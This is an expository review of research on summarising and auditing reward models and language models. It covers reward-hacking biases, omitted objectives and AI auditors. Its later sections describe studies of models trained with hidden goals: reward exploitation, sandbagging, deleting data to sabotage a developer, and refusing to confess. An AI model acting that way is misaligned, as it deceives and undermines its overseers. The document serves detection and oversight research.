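Extra training might help regardless of what the pairs contain, so they also retrained each reward model on the same total number of ordinary pairs. The table gives scores out of 100 on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks.

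| Reward model | Before | Ordinary pairs only | Ordinary and targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork V2 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

The targeted pairs helped, but ordinary pairs alone produced more than half of the improvement for every reward model. On another test of bias, JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs added a further 5.3 points for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral-7B, but only 0.3 for Skywork. Scores on a general test of judgement changed by at most about 2 points.

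A list of reasons can therefore be useful for repair even when fewer than half of its entries pass both tests, if someone filters it first.

### What do people make of these summaries?

Findeis et al., Clifford et al., and He et al. measured how well language models could use the principles or explanations, so their accuracy figures don't show how well a human reviewer would do with the same text.

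In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) did test people, although the summaries described the participants' own preferences. In one experiment, 450 people made choices in moral dilemmas, and in another, 449 chose between films. Language models had already identified ten qualities for each topic, such as emotional depth and suspense for films. A program estimated from 20 choices how much each participant valued each quality.

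Some participants also saw the program's guesses in words after each choice. One group could keep or remove each guess, while another could move it along a five-step scale from wanting to skip films with that quality to loving them. At the end, participants in both groups compared two summaries of their preferences, one based on their choices alone and one that also used their corrections.

Both groups preferred the summary with their corrections, for films and for dilemmas. In three of the four cases, the corrections also improved predictions of choices the program hadn't seen, by 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points. In the fourth, where people could only keep or remove guesses about films, the corrections lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. That group still preferred the corrected summary by an average of 1.07 points on a six-point scale.

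Perhaps people liked seeing their own corrections in the summary. The comparison isn't exact, because participants judged summaries made with the program's original settings, and the researchers adjusted those settings before measuring accuracy. Still, the result is a reason not to use a reader's approval as a measure of accuracy. These participants at least knew their own taste in films, whereas a reviewer has no such knowledge to check a summary of a reward model against.

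## Do the features that matter most survive?

A reviewer who can't check a summary has to trust that it kept the features that matter. A feature can matter for at least three reasons: it is frequent, it changes the score a lot when it appears, or a mistake about it would have serious consequences. Software can measure the first two from data and scores. The third depends on what people want, which the learned objective doesn't contain.

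### A rare feature with a large weight

Suppose a reward model adds 1 point if an answer uses bullet points, as half of all answers do, and 10 points if it invents a quotation from an expert, as one answer in 1,000 does. The two features occur independently, and nothing else affects the score. If a feature appears in a share p of answers and has weight w, it contributes this much to the variance of the scores:

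p(1 − p)w²

Bullet points: 0.5 × 0.5 × 1² = 0.25
Invented quotations: 0.001 × 0.999 × 10² ≈ 0.10

A summary with room for only one feature keeps the bullet points, because leaving them out would add 0.25 to the distortion, while leaving out the quotations would add only 0.10. The summary would keep the quotations instead if their weight were large enough. For example, if an invented quotation earned 16 points, leaving out the quotations would add 0.256.

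Pairwise agreement never responds in this way. In about 0.2% of random pairs (2 × 0.001 × 0.999), one answer contains an invented quotation and the other does not. Even if an invented quotation changes the score by a million points, a summary that omits invented quotations gets the order wrong in at most 0.2% of pairs, and a developer could truthfully report 99.8% agreement.

That figure is for answers written before anyone trained a system on the reward model. Suppose the system now writes n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Any answer with an invented quotation outscores every answer without one, so the chance that the answer it keeps has one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

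| Answers to choose from | Winner has an invented quotation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Training usually does more than select the highest-scoring answer. It adjusts the system to produce high-scoring answers more often and then repeats the process, so a feature that starts in one answer in 1,000 can end up in nearly all of them. The summary would still list bullet points as the main feature the reward model rewards.

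Two things could prevent this. First, training can only reward what the system produces, so a feature that never appears may never spread, even if its weight is large. Second, the weight could be negative. If the objective deducted 10 points for an invented quotation, training would make such quotations even rarer. The summary would then have left out a safeguard rather than a danger, and the reviewer might reject a sound objective.

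### Cut-offs for rare principles

Some methods drop rare features on purpose. In Inverse Constitutional AI, which turns people's choices into written principles, Findeis and colleagues by default discard any principle relevant to less than 10% of the data, to avoid overly specific principles that won't apply to new cases.

The ranking of the remaining principles also favours those that apply often, because it subtracts a principle's incorrect votes from its correct ones. A principle that applies to 97% of pairs and matches people's choices in 57% of those, much like the one about overly long answers, scores about 14 net votes per 100 pairs. A principle that applies to one pair in 100 and is always right scores one.

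Clifford and colleagues set the minimum much lower in their refined version, at 2% or 4% of pairs depending on the model and dataset. But they estimate a principle's coverage, the share of pairs it applies to, from at most 100 sampled pairs, and in some runs they began discarding principles after about 20. A principle that applies to 5% of pairs has a 36% chance of not applying to any of the first 20, so the method can discard it even though its true coverage is above the minimum. Clifford and colleagues note that keeping useful principles with low coverage requires a larger sample, which takes more computation because a language model has to apply every candidate principle to every pair.

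The sparse autoencoders that Movva and colleagues trained on preference datasets have no such cut-off, but each has only 32 features. About four are active in each pair, so the average feature appears in 12.5% of pairs. The rarest of the 20 examples the researchers highlight, direct answers to questions about abortion in the PRISM dataset, appears in 4%.

Ignoring rare features in a dataset makes statistical sense. Among 1,000 preference pairs, only about two would have an invented quotation in just one of the answers. If people chose the answer with the quotation both times, that could easily be a coincidence, since random choices would produce the same result a quarter of the time. A method that accepted such evidence would fill the summary with chance patterns.

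This reason is much weaker for a reward model. A developer can write hundreds of answers with invented quotations and score them all, so they can learn about the feature's weight even though it is rare in the training data. But they have to think of testing for invented quotations.

### When a short list finds a serious fault

The best evidence in favour of short lists is the preference against refusals in data from Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena), which Movva and colleagues found with just 32 features. Refusals differed between the two answers in 16% of pairs, and refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Headings, lists and bold text were more common, at 45% of pairs, but raised the chance of winning by only 19 points. Because the preference against refusals was frequent and influential as well as dangerous, a method that selected only for frequency and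 influence still found it.

Other serious preferences were also common enough to appear. In the HH-RLHF dataset, 9% of pairs differed in whether an answer complied with a violent or illegal request. Complying lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points, the opposite of the preference in the Arena data. A developer who mixed the two datasets would train on conflicting signals about safety, and a short list from each dataset would be enough to reveal the conflict.

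It takes very few examples to find some common faults. He et al. found their six suspected biases in one reward model by generating explanations for only 50 pairs. A sample that small would usually miss a fault that appears in one answer in 1,000.

Faults in reward models can persist after researchers have found them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three. It also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards answers in particular positions.

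A short list can also miss a feature that is common in ordinary use but doesn't vary in the data. Movva and colleagues point out that if both answers in every pair express secular values, or both express traditional ones, we can't tell from the choices which values people prefer. A reward model trained on those choices will still score secular and traditional answers, perhaps quite differently. Those scores may depend on the language model it was built on, as in Christian and colleagues' comparison of Gemma and Llama, and a summary of the preference data can't include that influence.

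### What happens to an attribute that the objective omits?

In each of these cases, a summary leaves out something that may be in the objective. The objective can also leave out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which such an omission always leads to a bad outcome.

In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The person gives a robot a substitute objective, or proxy, that includes only some of these attributes. One example is a system that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and effect on the community's well-being. The total value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100.

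Suppose revenue and engagement start at 4 each, diversity and well-being start at 5.8 each, and nothing can fall below zero. The total is 19.6. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement takes resources from the other two. The total first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the others are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

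If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise the system could improve its score by taking a little more from one that wasn't. The minimum might still be tolerable.

The main theorem gives conditions under which the outcome is as bad as anyone cares to name:

- The person's utility and the use of resources both change continuously and rise whenever any attribute rises.
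- The proxy rises with each attribute it includes, and nobody changes it while the robot pushes it as high as it can go.
- For any level of utility, the achievable states at or above that level lie within limits. No attribute can rise or fall forever while the person stays at least that well off.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Among the achievable states that give the person at least some chosen level of utility, one has the highest proxy score. Shifting a little from an omitted attribute to an included one raises the score further, so the robot's highest-scoring state must fall below the chosen level. This is true however low that level is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that if the third condition fails, some proxy exists that doesn't force this result.

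The theorem concerns what an objective omits, so it doesn't directly apply to an explanation. A robot trained on the full objective still responds to a feature the explanation leaves out. If a summary of the garden robot's objective mentions parcels and steps but not flower beds, the robot still loses 5 points for each bed it crosses.

But a reviewer who reads that summary can't tell whether the penalty for flower beds is missing only from the summary or also from the robot's objective. A penalty in the objective gives the beds some protection, but without one the robot will flatten a bed to save a single step. The reviewer can't find out from a list of the most influential features, because a feature with no weight would never be on it.

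The theorem applies more directly when a developer trains a system on the summary itself. Findeis and colleagues suggest using their lists of principles to label new data and create interpretable reward models. Anything people care about that the list leaves out then becomes an omitted attribute, which the system may sacrifice if the theorem's other conditions hold.

Another result from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is relevant to choosing features for a short list. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from a small increase in it, divided by the extra resources that increase uses. If the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes and the robot doesn't waste resources, raising the proxy's score is guaranteed to help the person, but only near the starting point.

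In the example, revenue and engagement are the most sensitive at the start, when they are at 4 and the others are at 5.8. Once revenue and engagement pass 5, diversity and well-being become more sensitive, and the proxy now leaves out the best pair to include. A developer's list of what matters most can be correct when written and become wrong because the system has acted on it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend that people keep updating the objective as the system changes the world, or that the system leave unlisted attributes as they are.

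### Simplified models in new cases

A simplified description can also fail in new cases even when the original has not changed. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small language models, not reward models. They trained networks on sequences with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, a network has to find the most recent one still open.

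The researchers simplified the part of the network that does this, which represented each bracket as a list of numbers, by keeping only the few directions in which those numbers varied most. With four directions, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on new sequences that followed familiar patterns of opening and closing. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's.

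Simplifying seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost finer details. The coarse information was enough for familiar patterns. Friedman and colleagues suggest that networks represent some features more strongly than others, partly because they are common or easy to compute, and that simplifying keeps the strongly represented ones. But a weakly represented feature can still be essential in a new case.

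In this test, the simplified network made the original look less capable than it was. The researchers also tried a simplification that let the network look back at only one earlier bracket at a time. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, this version did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time, so a reviewer who studied it would have overestimated the original.

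The researchers found similar gaps in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Agreement between the original and simplified models was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models hadn't seen in training. The largest gap came from a component that seems to copy names from earlier in a program. When they simplified it, the model's predictions for repeated names stayed the same 75% of the time in Java but as little as 61% in another language. These figures include only characters that the original model predicted correctly.

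The gap was smaller for spaces and Java keywords, and there was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting than in training. Friedman and colleagues also simplified internal numbers rather than writing a summary in words, so the size of these gaps is little evidence of how far a list of principles would depart from the learned objective. But a developer who checks a summary only on the kind of cases it came from is testing it where it is most likely to succeed.

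### Searching for biases automatically

Researchers can search automatically for faults well beyond an existing dataset. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models to propose and test possible biases in a Skywork reward model that then ranked first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They wrote 20 topics, such as requests for the assistant's opinion on politics, and generated prompts for each.

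One language model used sampled answers and their scores to suggest features that might raise the reward model's score. Another edited answers to add or remove each feature. The program then kept the features that most raised the reward model's score while making the answer worse according to a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It generated variations on these features and repeated the process.

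The judge gives this search a rough standard of what people would object to, which a list of influential features lacks. The search found 17 candidate biases in seven of the 20 topics. In a final test on new prompts, ten of the 17 significantly raised the reward model's score and significantly reduced the judge's preference for a response.

Some of these features were serious flaws. When users asked about invented events, the reward model favoured answers with a brief, unsourced quotation from a named official. The researchers then tested the broader feature and found that adding specific but false details about the event raised the score by an average of 2.52 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred, but the judge preferred the answers with false details only 16% of the time.

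The most surprising bias was towards triple spaces between words in answers about politics. Hardly anyone writes this way, so no summary of ordinary answers would mention it. The search found it partly by luck, because one sampled answer contained a typing error. That error led the program to suggest spelling mistakes, then repeated words, then extra spaces. The reward model gave lower scores to answers with spelling mistakes or repeated words, but higher scores to answers with extra spaces.

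Wang and colleagues caution that a system trained on the reward model might never learn to use triple spaces, because its normal answers are far from that style. The judge can't rank the biases by how much harm they would do. In the search, the judge preferred the triple-spaced answers only 3% of the time, so it rejected odd spacing more consistently than false information.

The search also showed that a bias can be common within one topic but invisible in an overall average. On a broad mixture of prompts, bold text was the only one of seven kinds of formatting that the reward model favoured. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. If lists earned 2 extra points in how-to guides and nothing elsewhere, and how-to guides were 5% of prompts, the average effect would be 0.1 points.

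Rare features remain hard to find even this way. Wang and colleagues added known biases to a reward model and checked whether the first step would suggest them. It did best when a fair share of the sampled answers had the feature and a fair share didn't. The later variations can reach features that no sampled answer has, as they did with triple spaces, but nobody knows how many they miss. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) instead uses the reward model to search for its own failures, without starting from a list of features.

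Asking a model for its reasons is a poor substitute for such searches. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They found features that changed the decisions but didn't appear in the models' written reasoning, including gender, race, fluency in Spanish and formality of writing. These were language models making decisions, not reward models, but the result suggests that a summary based on a system's own account may omit a feature that is both common and consequential.

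### Exceptions that a reward model has memorised

A summary can also include a preference that the reward model doesn't apply to new cases. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained small reward models on two preference datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained the same model 25 times and left each person's choices out of five of those runs. This let them compare how well the model predicted a choice with and without training on it. If it gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.9 with training and 0.4 without, the memorisation score would be 0.5.

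The reward models tended to rely on simple rules for pairs they hadn't seen, such as preferring longer answers and answers that complied with the request. They memorised the exceptions. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs included many where people had preferred a very short answer, sometimes a single word. The models also had to memorise the cases where people preferred a refusal.

Suppose a reviewer summarises a reward model from its scores on its own training pairs. The model scores the refusals in those pairs correctly, so the summary might include "prefers to refuse dangerous requests". On a new dangerous request, though, the same model could fall back on favouring compliance. Verhoeven and colleagues didn't test summaries, but their results are a strong reason to build and check them on pairs the reward model wasn't trained on.

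The reward models also memorised details of how the researchers had collected the data. In PRISM, the strongest influence on memorisation was which language model had written an answer. In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen choices by a group of less educated participants. The main difference Verhoeven and colleagues found between this group and the others was that almost all of its members had joined in a second round of recruitment. A feature like this can influence a reward model without reflecting anyone's preference, and a summary might describe it as a taste for a certain style.

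More surprisingly, the most heavily memorised pairs in both datasets tended to be those where people had a strong preference, although memorisation would seem more useful for difficult pairs than for easy ones that general rules could handle. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores grows, so a model can reduce it by becoming more certain about pairs it already gets right.

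These reward models had only 1 billion parameters, but a smaller set of runs with 3 billion gave similar results. Verhoeven and colleagues also trained them for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one. The extra passes probably increased memorisation, so reward models trained for less time may memorise less.

### Which features tend to survive?

A feature is likely to survive in a short description if it is common, often differs between the two answers in a pair, and affects the score in much the same way whatever the topic. Length, formatting and refusals meet these conditions in at least some datasets. A feature is likely to be left out if it is rare or matters only for a narrow topic or in unfamiliar situations. How much harm a feature could do doesn't affect whether it survives unless the method includes some standard of harm, as the automatic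 search does with its judge.

Whether the preference against refusals makes the list of principles can depend on frequency alone. Refusals appeared in 16% of the Arena pairs, above the 10% cut-off in Inverse Constitutional AI. If users had made a tenth as many requests that a chatbot might refuse, the figure would have been about 1.6%, below even the 2% minimum in the refined version. The principle would then probably not have made the list, even though people could have disliked refusals just as strongly and a reward model could have learned to reward the same dangerous answers.

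## How can the same attention cover more of the objective?

A short list chosen by frequency will omit a rare preference, however carefully the reviewer reads it. A longer list takes more attention, so a reviewer with a fixed amount of attention has to use it differently. A developer can help by arranging the explanation so it is easier to learn, asking fewer and better questions, choosing which cases to review, or having AI systems do most of the reading.

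### A general rule and its exceptions

In the earlier example, lists raise the score only in how-to guides. A rule without exceptions can give only their average effect, which is wrong for every prompt. Adding the exception takes only a few more words and makes the rule correct for all prompts: "Lists add nothing, except in how-to guides, where they add 2 points."

Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, tested this format on a model that predicts house prices. Their program approximates the model's prices with a weighted sum of four features: bathrooms, living area, quality grade and age. It then looks for the best way to divide the houses into two groups, which turned out to be at 2,500 square feet. The smaller houses, which are the majority, get the basic weights, and the larger ones get those weights plus an adjustment:

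price = (w₁ + Δ₁)x₁ + (w₂ + Δ₂)x₂ + …, with every Δ equal to zero for smaller houses

In one version, each extra thousand square feet added $95,000 to the price of a smaller house and a further $120,000 to the price of a larger one. The program also penalises large adjustments, which keeps some adjustments at zero, so the reader has less to learn.

The researchers compared this format with a single rule, two separate rules and a different rule for each house. Each of 160 participants estimated the model's price for 30 houses, first with the explanation hidden and then with it visible. The table shows how far the explanations were from the model's prices, and then people's error and speed when the explanation was hidden.

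| Explanation | Error of the explanation | Error of people's estimates | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rule | $68,000 | $270,000 | 47 seconds |
| Rule with exceptions | $54,000 | $173,000 | 47 seconds |
| Two separate rules | $49,000 | $173,000 | 56 seconds |
| One rule per house | $32,000 | $173,000 | 56 seconds |

Some rows share a figure because the researchers pooled formats with similar results. They had predicted different groupings, so another experiment would have to confirm these.

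People who learned the rule with exceptions were as fast as those who learned a single rule, and much more accurate. But people who learned two separate rules were just as accurate as the exceptions group and remembered the weights about as well. Compared with two rules, the exception format therefore saved about nine seconds per estimate but did not improve understanding.

Even the more accurate groups made large errors, averaging 29% of the average house price. The session took a median of 96 minutes, and another 336 people had failed a screening test on how to use the explanations.

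Participants also saw small and large houses mixed together, so the experiment mainly tested a layout rather than a lesson that teaches the general rule first. Baniecki and colleagues presented explanations one after another, and the machine learning experts in their study performed better. Neither experiment involved a learned objective.

The main weakness of this format for a reviewer is that the program chooses the division that most reduces the average error, so it would seldom include a rare exception, even a dangerous one.

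### Questions that separate the candidates

A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates. In the ideal case, twenty answers are enough to single out one of a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Questions that divide the candidates this evenly are hard to find.

The system in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* looks for such questions when it learns temporal logic rules from a user. It starts with ten labelled runs, lists every formula up to a certain size, and discards those that conflict with the labels. It takes the shortest remaining formula as its guess, picks a second one to compare, and searches for a run that one accepts and the other rejects. The user says whether that run is acceptable, and the system discards every formula that misclassifies it. If no run distinguishes the two formulas, they mean the same thing, and the system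 drops the second without asking the user.

For example, a user might want a robot to deliver each object before it picks up another. The system guesses that every pickup must eventually be followed by a delivery. A run with two pickups followed by one delivery satisfies the guess but breaks the user's rule. The user rejects the run, which eliminates the guess.

The table shows how many labels the system needed when it could query any sequence of events. The last column includes the ten initial runs.

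| Size of the correct formula | Average number of formulas listed | Labels needed with perfect halving | Labels needed on average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56,000 | 16 | 15.7 (10–20) |
| 6 | 536,000 | 20 | 18.6 (14–22) |
| 7 | 3.9 million | 22 | 20.9 (13–32) |

The averages can be lower than the ideal number because many of the formulas are different ways of writing the same rule, and because some rules take fewer questions to identify. The system found the right rule every time, provided it compared its guess with all the remaining candidates. However, the questions aren't guaranteed to split the candidates so evenly. The researchers could prove only that each question after the initial runs eliminates at least one distinct rule, so an unlucky user might have to answer almost as many questions as there are rules.

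In these tests, a program labeled the runs in place of a user and never made a mistake. If a real user mislabeled a run, the system would permanently discard the correct formula. Someone who labels each run correctly 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, has only a 34% chance of getting 21 labels right in a row.

Users can also give hints, such as that something required is missing. Narrowing the search with correct hints reduced the number of labels needed by up to 16%, but with incorrect hints the system found the right rule in only 54% to 74% of runs. Using the hints only to decide which rivals to compare first was safer, because wrong hints then never prevented the system from finding the rule, as long as it eventually compared every rival.

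This system learns what the user wants, which may differ from what an AI system has learned. But a developer could use the same idea to choose between several descriptions of a reward model. A program would look for pairs of answers where the descriptions predict different winners, then use the reward model's own scores to check which predictions were right. The reviewer could then focus on judging the description that best predicted those scores.

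The right description has to be among the candidates, though. In one run, listing every formula up to size 9 already produced 31 million candidates, and a reward model is far more complicated than a formula with nine parts.

### Choosing which cases to review

A program can find cases where two descriptions disagree even if nobody knows what the fault is. The experiments with temporal logic suggest these cases can be much more useful than random ones.

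In a quicker version, the system compared its guess with only three rivals at a time and stopped if none of them led to a question. It ended with the wrong rule in 135 of 320 attempts in simulated worlds, such as an office and a taxi service. Checking each wrong rule on 60 random runs exposed three of the 135, and checking on 300 exposed 21. The version that compared all the rivals found the right rule every time and needed only about two to four more labels per attempt on average.

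The wrong rules that passed the random tests differed from the right rule on at most 0.2% of random runs. An error rate that low might be acceptable if a taxi's errors are strange routes, but not if they include driving through a crowd.

Looking for disagreements between two descriptions of a reward model won't reveal a fault that both omit. Suppose each description has a 20% chance of mentioning a rare fault, independently of the other. The chance that exactly one mentions it, which could produce a disagreement, is 32%, and the chance that neither does is 64%. If both descriptions come from the same data with the same frequency cut-off, they will tend to omit the same things, and disagreements will be even rarer. Comparing descriptions made in different ways should therefore help, for example principles derived from people's choices and features found inside the reward model.

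Robotics researchers use other signals to decide when a person should step in. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour. One method, ThriftyDAgger, has a person step in when a robot's situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, within a limit on how often people can intervene. In another, HG-DAgger, a person takes over a self-driving car whenever they think it is unsafe. The method then uses those moments to set the uncertainty level at which the car should flag a situation itself.

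These methods don't need a description of the fault in advance, but each depends on a signal that can miss it. Wan and colleagues find that judgements that are easier to collect and more frequent generally reveal less about whether a robot is doing its task well. A robot's uncertainty is among the easiest signals to collect, but it reveals more about the robot than about the task. The garden robot, for example, could be certain that driving over a sleeping hedgehog earns the most reward.

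A developer needs a standard of harm from outside the learned objective to choose cases by their stakes. The automatic search for reward model biases used a separate judge as that standard. A reviewer could start with the cases where the judge and the reward model disagree most strongly, but those cases would not include harms that both miss.

### AI systems that do the reading

Researchers test auditors by hiding something in a model for them to find. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 by training a language model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in its reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the goal.

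An AI auditor can repeat such a test from scratch, whereas people can't once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI auditor investigated the same model by chatting with it, searching its training data and examining its internal features. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts and often fixated on an early guess. Running many auditors in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The features and the search of the training data were essential to this result. But Anthropic had used the test while developing the auditor, so the auditor might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

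AuditBench is a broader test with 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to confess their behaviour when asked. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) during each investigation. It then had to make ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

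The auditor could always chat with the model. The table shows how often it succeeded with various additional tools. For some of these tools, a second AI system wrote many different prompts and collected the responses.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Having the model continue a plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
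| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any one of these three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from another auditing system | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal numbers to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Even a useful tool could fail to help this auditor. In two-thirds of the investigations where the auditor could have the model continue a plain text but had no helper, it never did so. The adjustment for honesty did harm because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on those faults.

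The auditor's success also depended on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which type is more like a model that has developed a bad goal by accident.

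The evidence on tools that look inside a model is mixed. With a sparse autoencoder, AuditBench's auditor discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 attempts, compared with one in 16 without it, but the tool helped little overall. *Would this change your answer?* gave AI predictors a transcript of a language model's behaviour and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. Three tools for reading the model's internal activity did not improve the predictions. The tools usually described the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never indicated whether that part of the prompt caused the behaviour. They may be more useful for revealing something a transcript doesn't show, such as a hidden goal.

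Some results with these tools came only after the researchers knew what they were looking for. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators tried to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Several techniques looked promising after the game ended, but the paper warns that this is weak evidence that they would have worked during the game.

A more capable auditor did much better on a narrower task. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had GPT-6 Astra examine models that predict how patients will fare after a stroke. The researchers planted a flaw in 24 of the 32 models, such as treating an established risk factor as protective. Astra couldn't see inside the models but could request an unlimited number of predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, and a typical audit took 16 minutes.

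The instructions named the three types of flaw to look for, although they didn't mention that anyone had planted one. A simple script that the researchers wrote for those three types found all 24 flaws. The experiment can't show how well Astra would detect an unexpected type of flaw, which is where a general auditor would be most useful. These models also predicted medical outcomes and had no goals.

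### Who checks the assistant?

An assistant that reads everything still has to decide what to tell the reviewer. The reviewer sees only what it selects, so they must judge whether it has invented problems or left out important ones.

Astra's reports contained many false or trivial alarms. Astra listed an average of 10 problems for each flawed model and 17 for each sound one. Of the problems the researchers could check, 60% failed their test. Most of these were real but minor irregularities, although 15% of the checkable problems didn't seem to exist.

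In 68 of the 69 successful audits of flawed models, the planted flaw came first in the list, so a reviewer who read only the first item would almost always have seen it. But 21 of the 24 audits of sound models also reported at least one problem, and in 11 of those the first item was something the researchers couldn't find in the model.

For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. An AI auditor tested these and two harmless models, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. Reading every transcript would have left less than four seconds for each.

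The researcher classified all five models correctly, but the auditor's summary reports and average scores clearly identified only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts that scored highest for various kinds of worrying behaviour, including bizarre behaviour. The auditor had almost always recognised sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of them, because the harmless models also behaved badly at times.

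A reviewer in the same position should therefore ask for the highest-scoring cases as well as the summary. How much this helps depends on how well the assistant scores individual cases, which may be harder when a model hides what it is doing. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteur models to conceal the sabotage, and one of the models wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

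A specific finding is often much easier to check than to discover, so a reviewer doesn't have to rely entirely on trusting the assistant. Hardly anyone would think to ask whether a reward model favours triple spaces between words, but once an assistant has reported it, a reviewer can check within minutes by scoring a few answers with normal and triple spacing. Sheshadri and colleagues saw the same difference among their AI auditors, which often had evidence of a hidden behaviour but failed to guess what it was.

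A program can do much of this checking too. Liu and Yang suggest automatically testing each reported problem on the model before a person reads it. The reviewer would then spend less time on false alarms and more on deciding whether the confirmed problems matter.

Some claims are harder to check than others. A reviewer can test "this reward model favours invented quotations" with a few pairs of answers, but testing "this language model is secretly loyal to a foreign government" might take a long investigation. No quick test can confirm a report that nothing is wrong.

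A developer can estimate how much an assistant misses by planting faults in copies of a model and counting how many the assistant reports. A perfect result still leaves some doubt, because an assistant that misses 14% of faults would find all 20 faults in a random sample about 5% of the time.

The result also applies only to faults like the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a single behaviour deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that develops naturally. An assistant that finds every planted fault may still miss faults that ordinary training produces.
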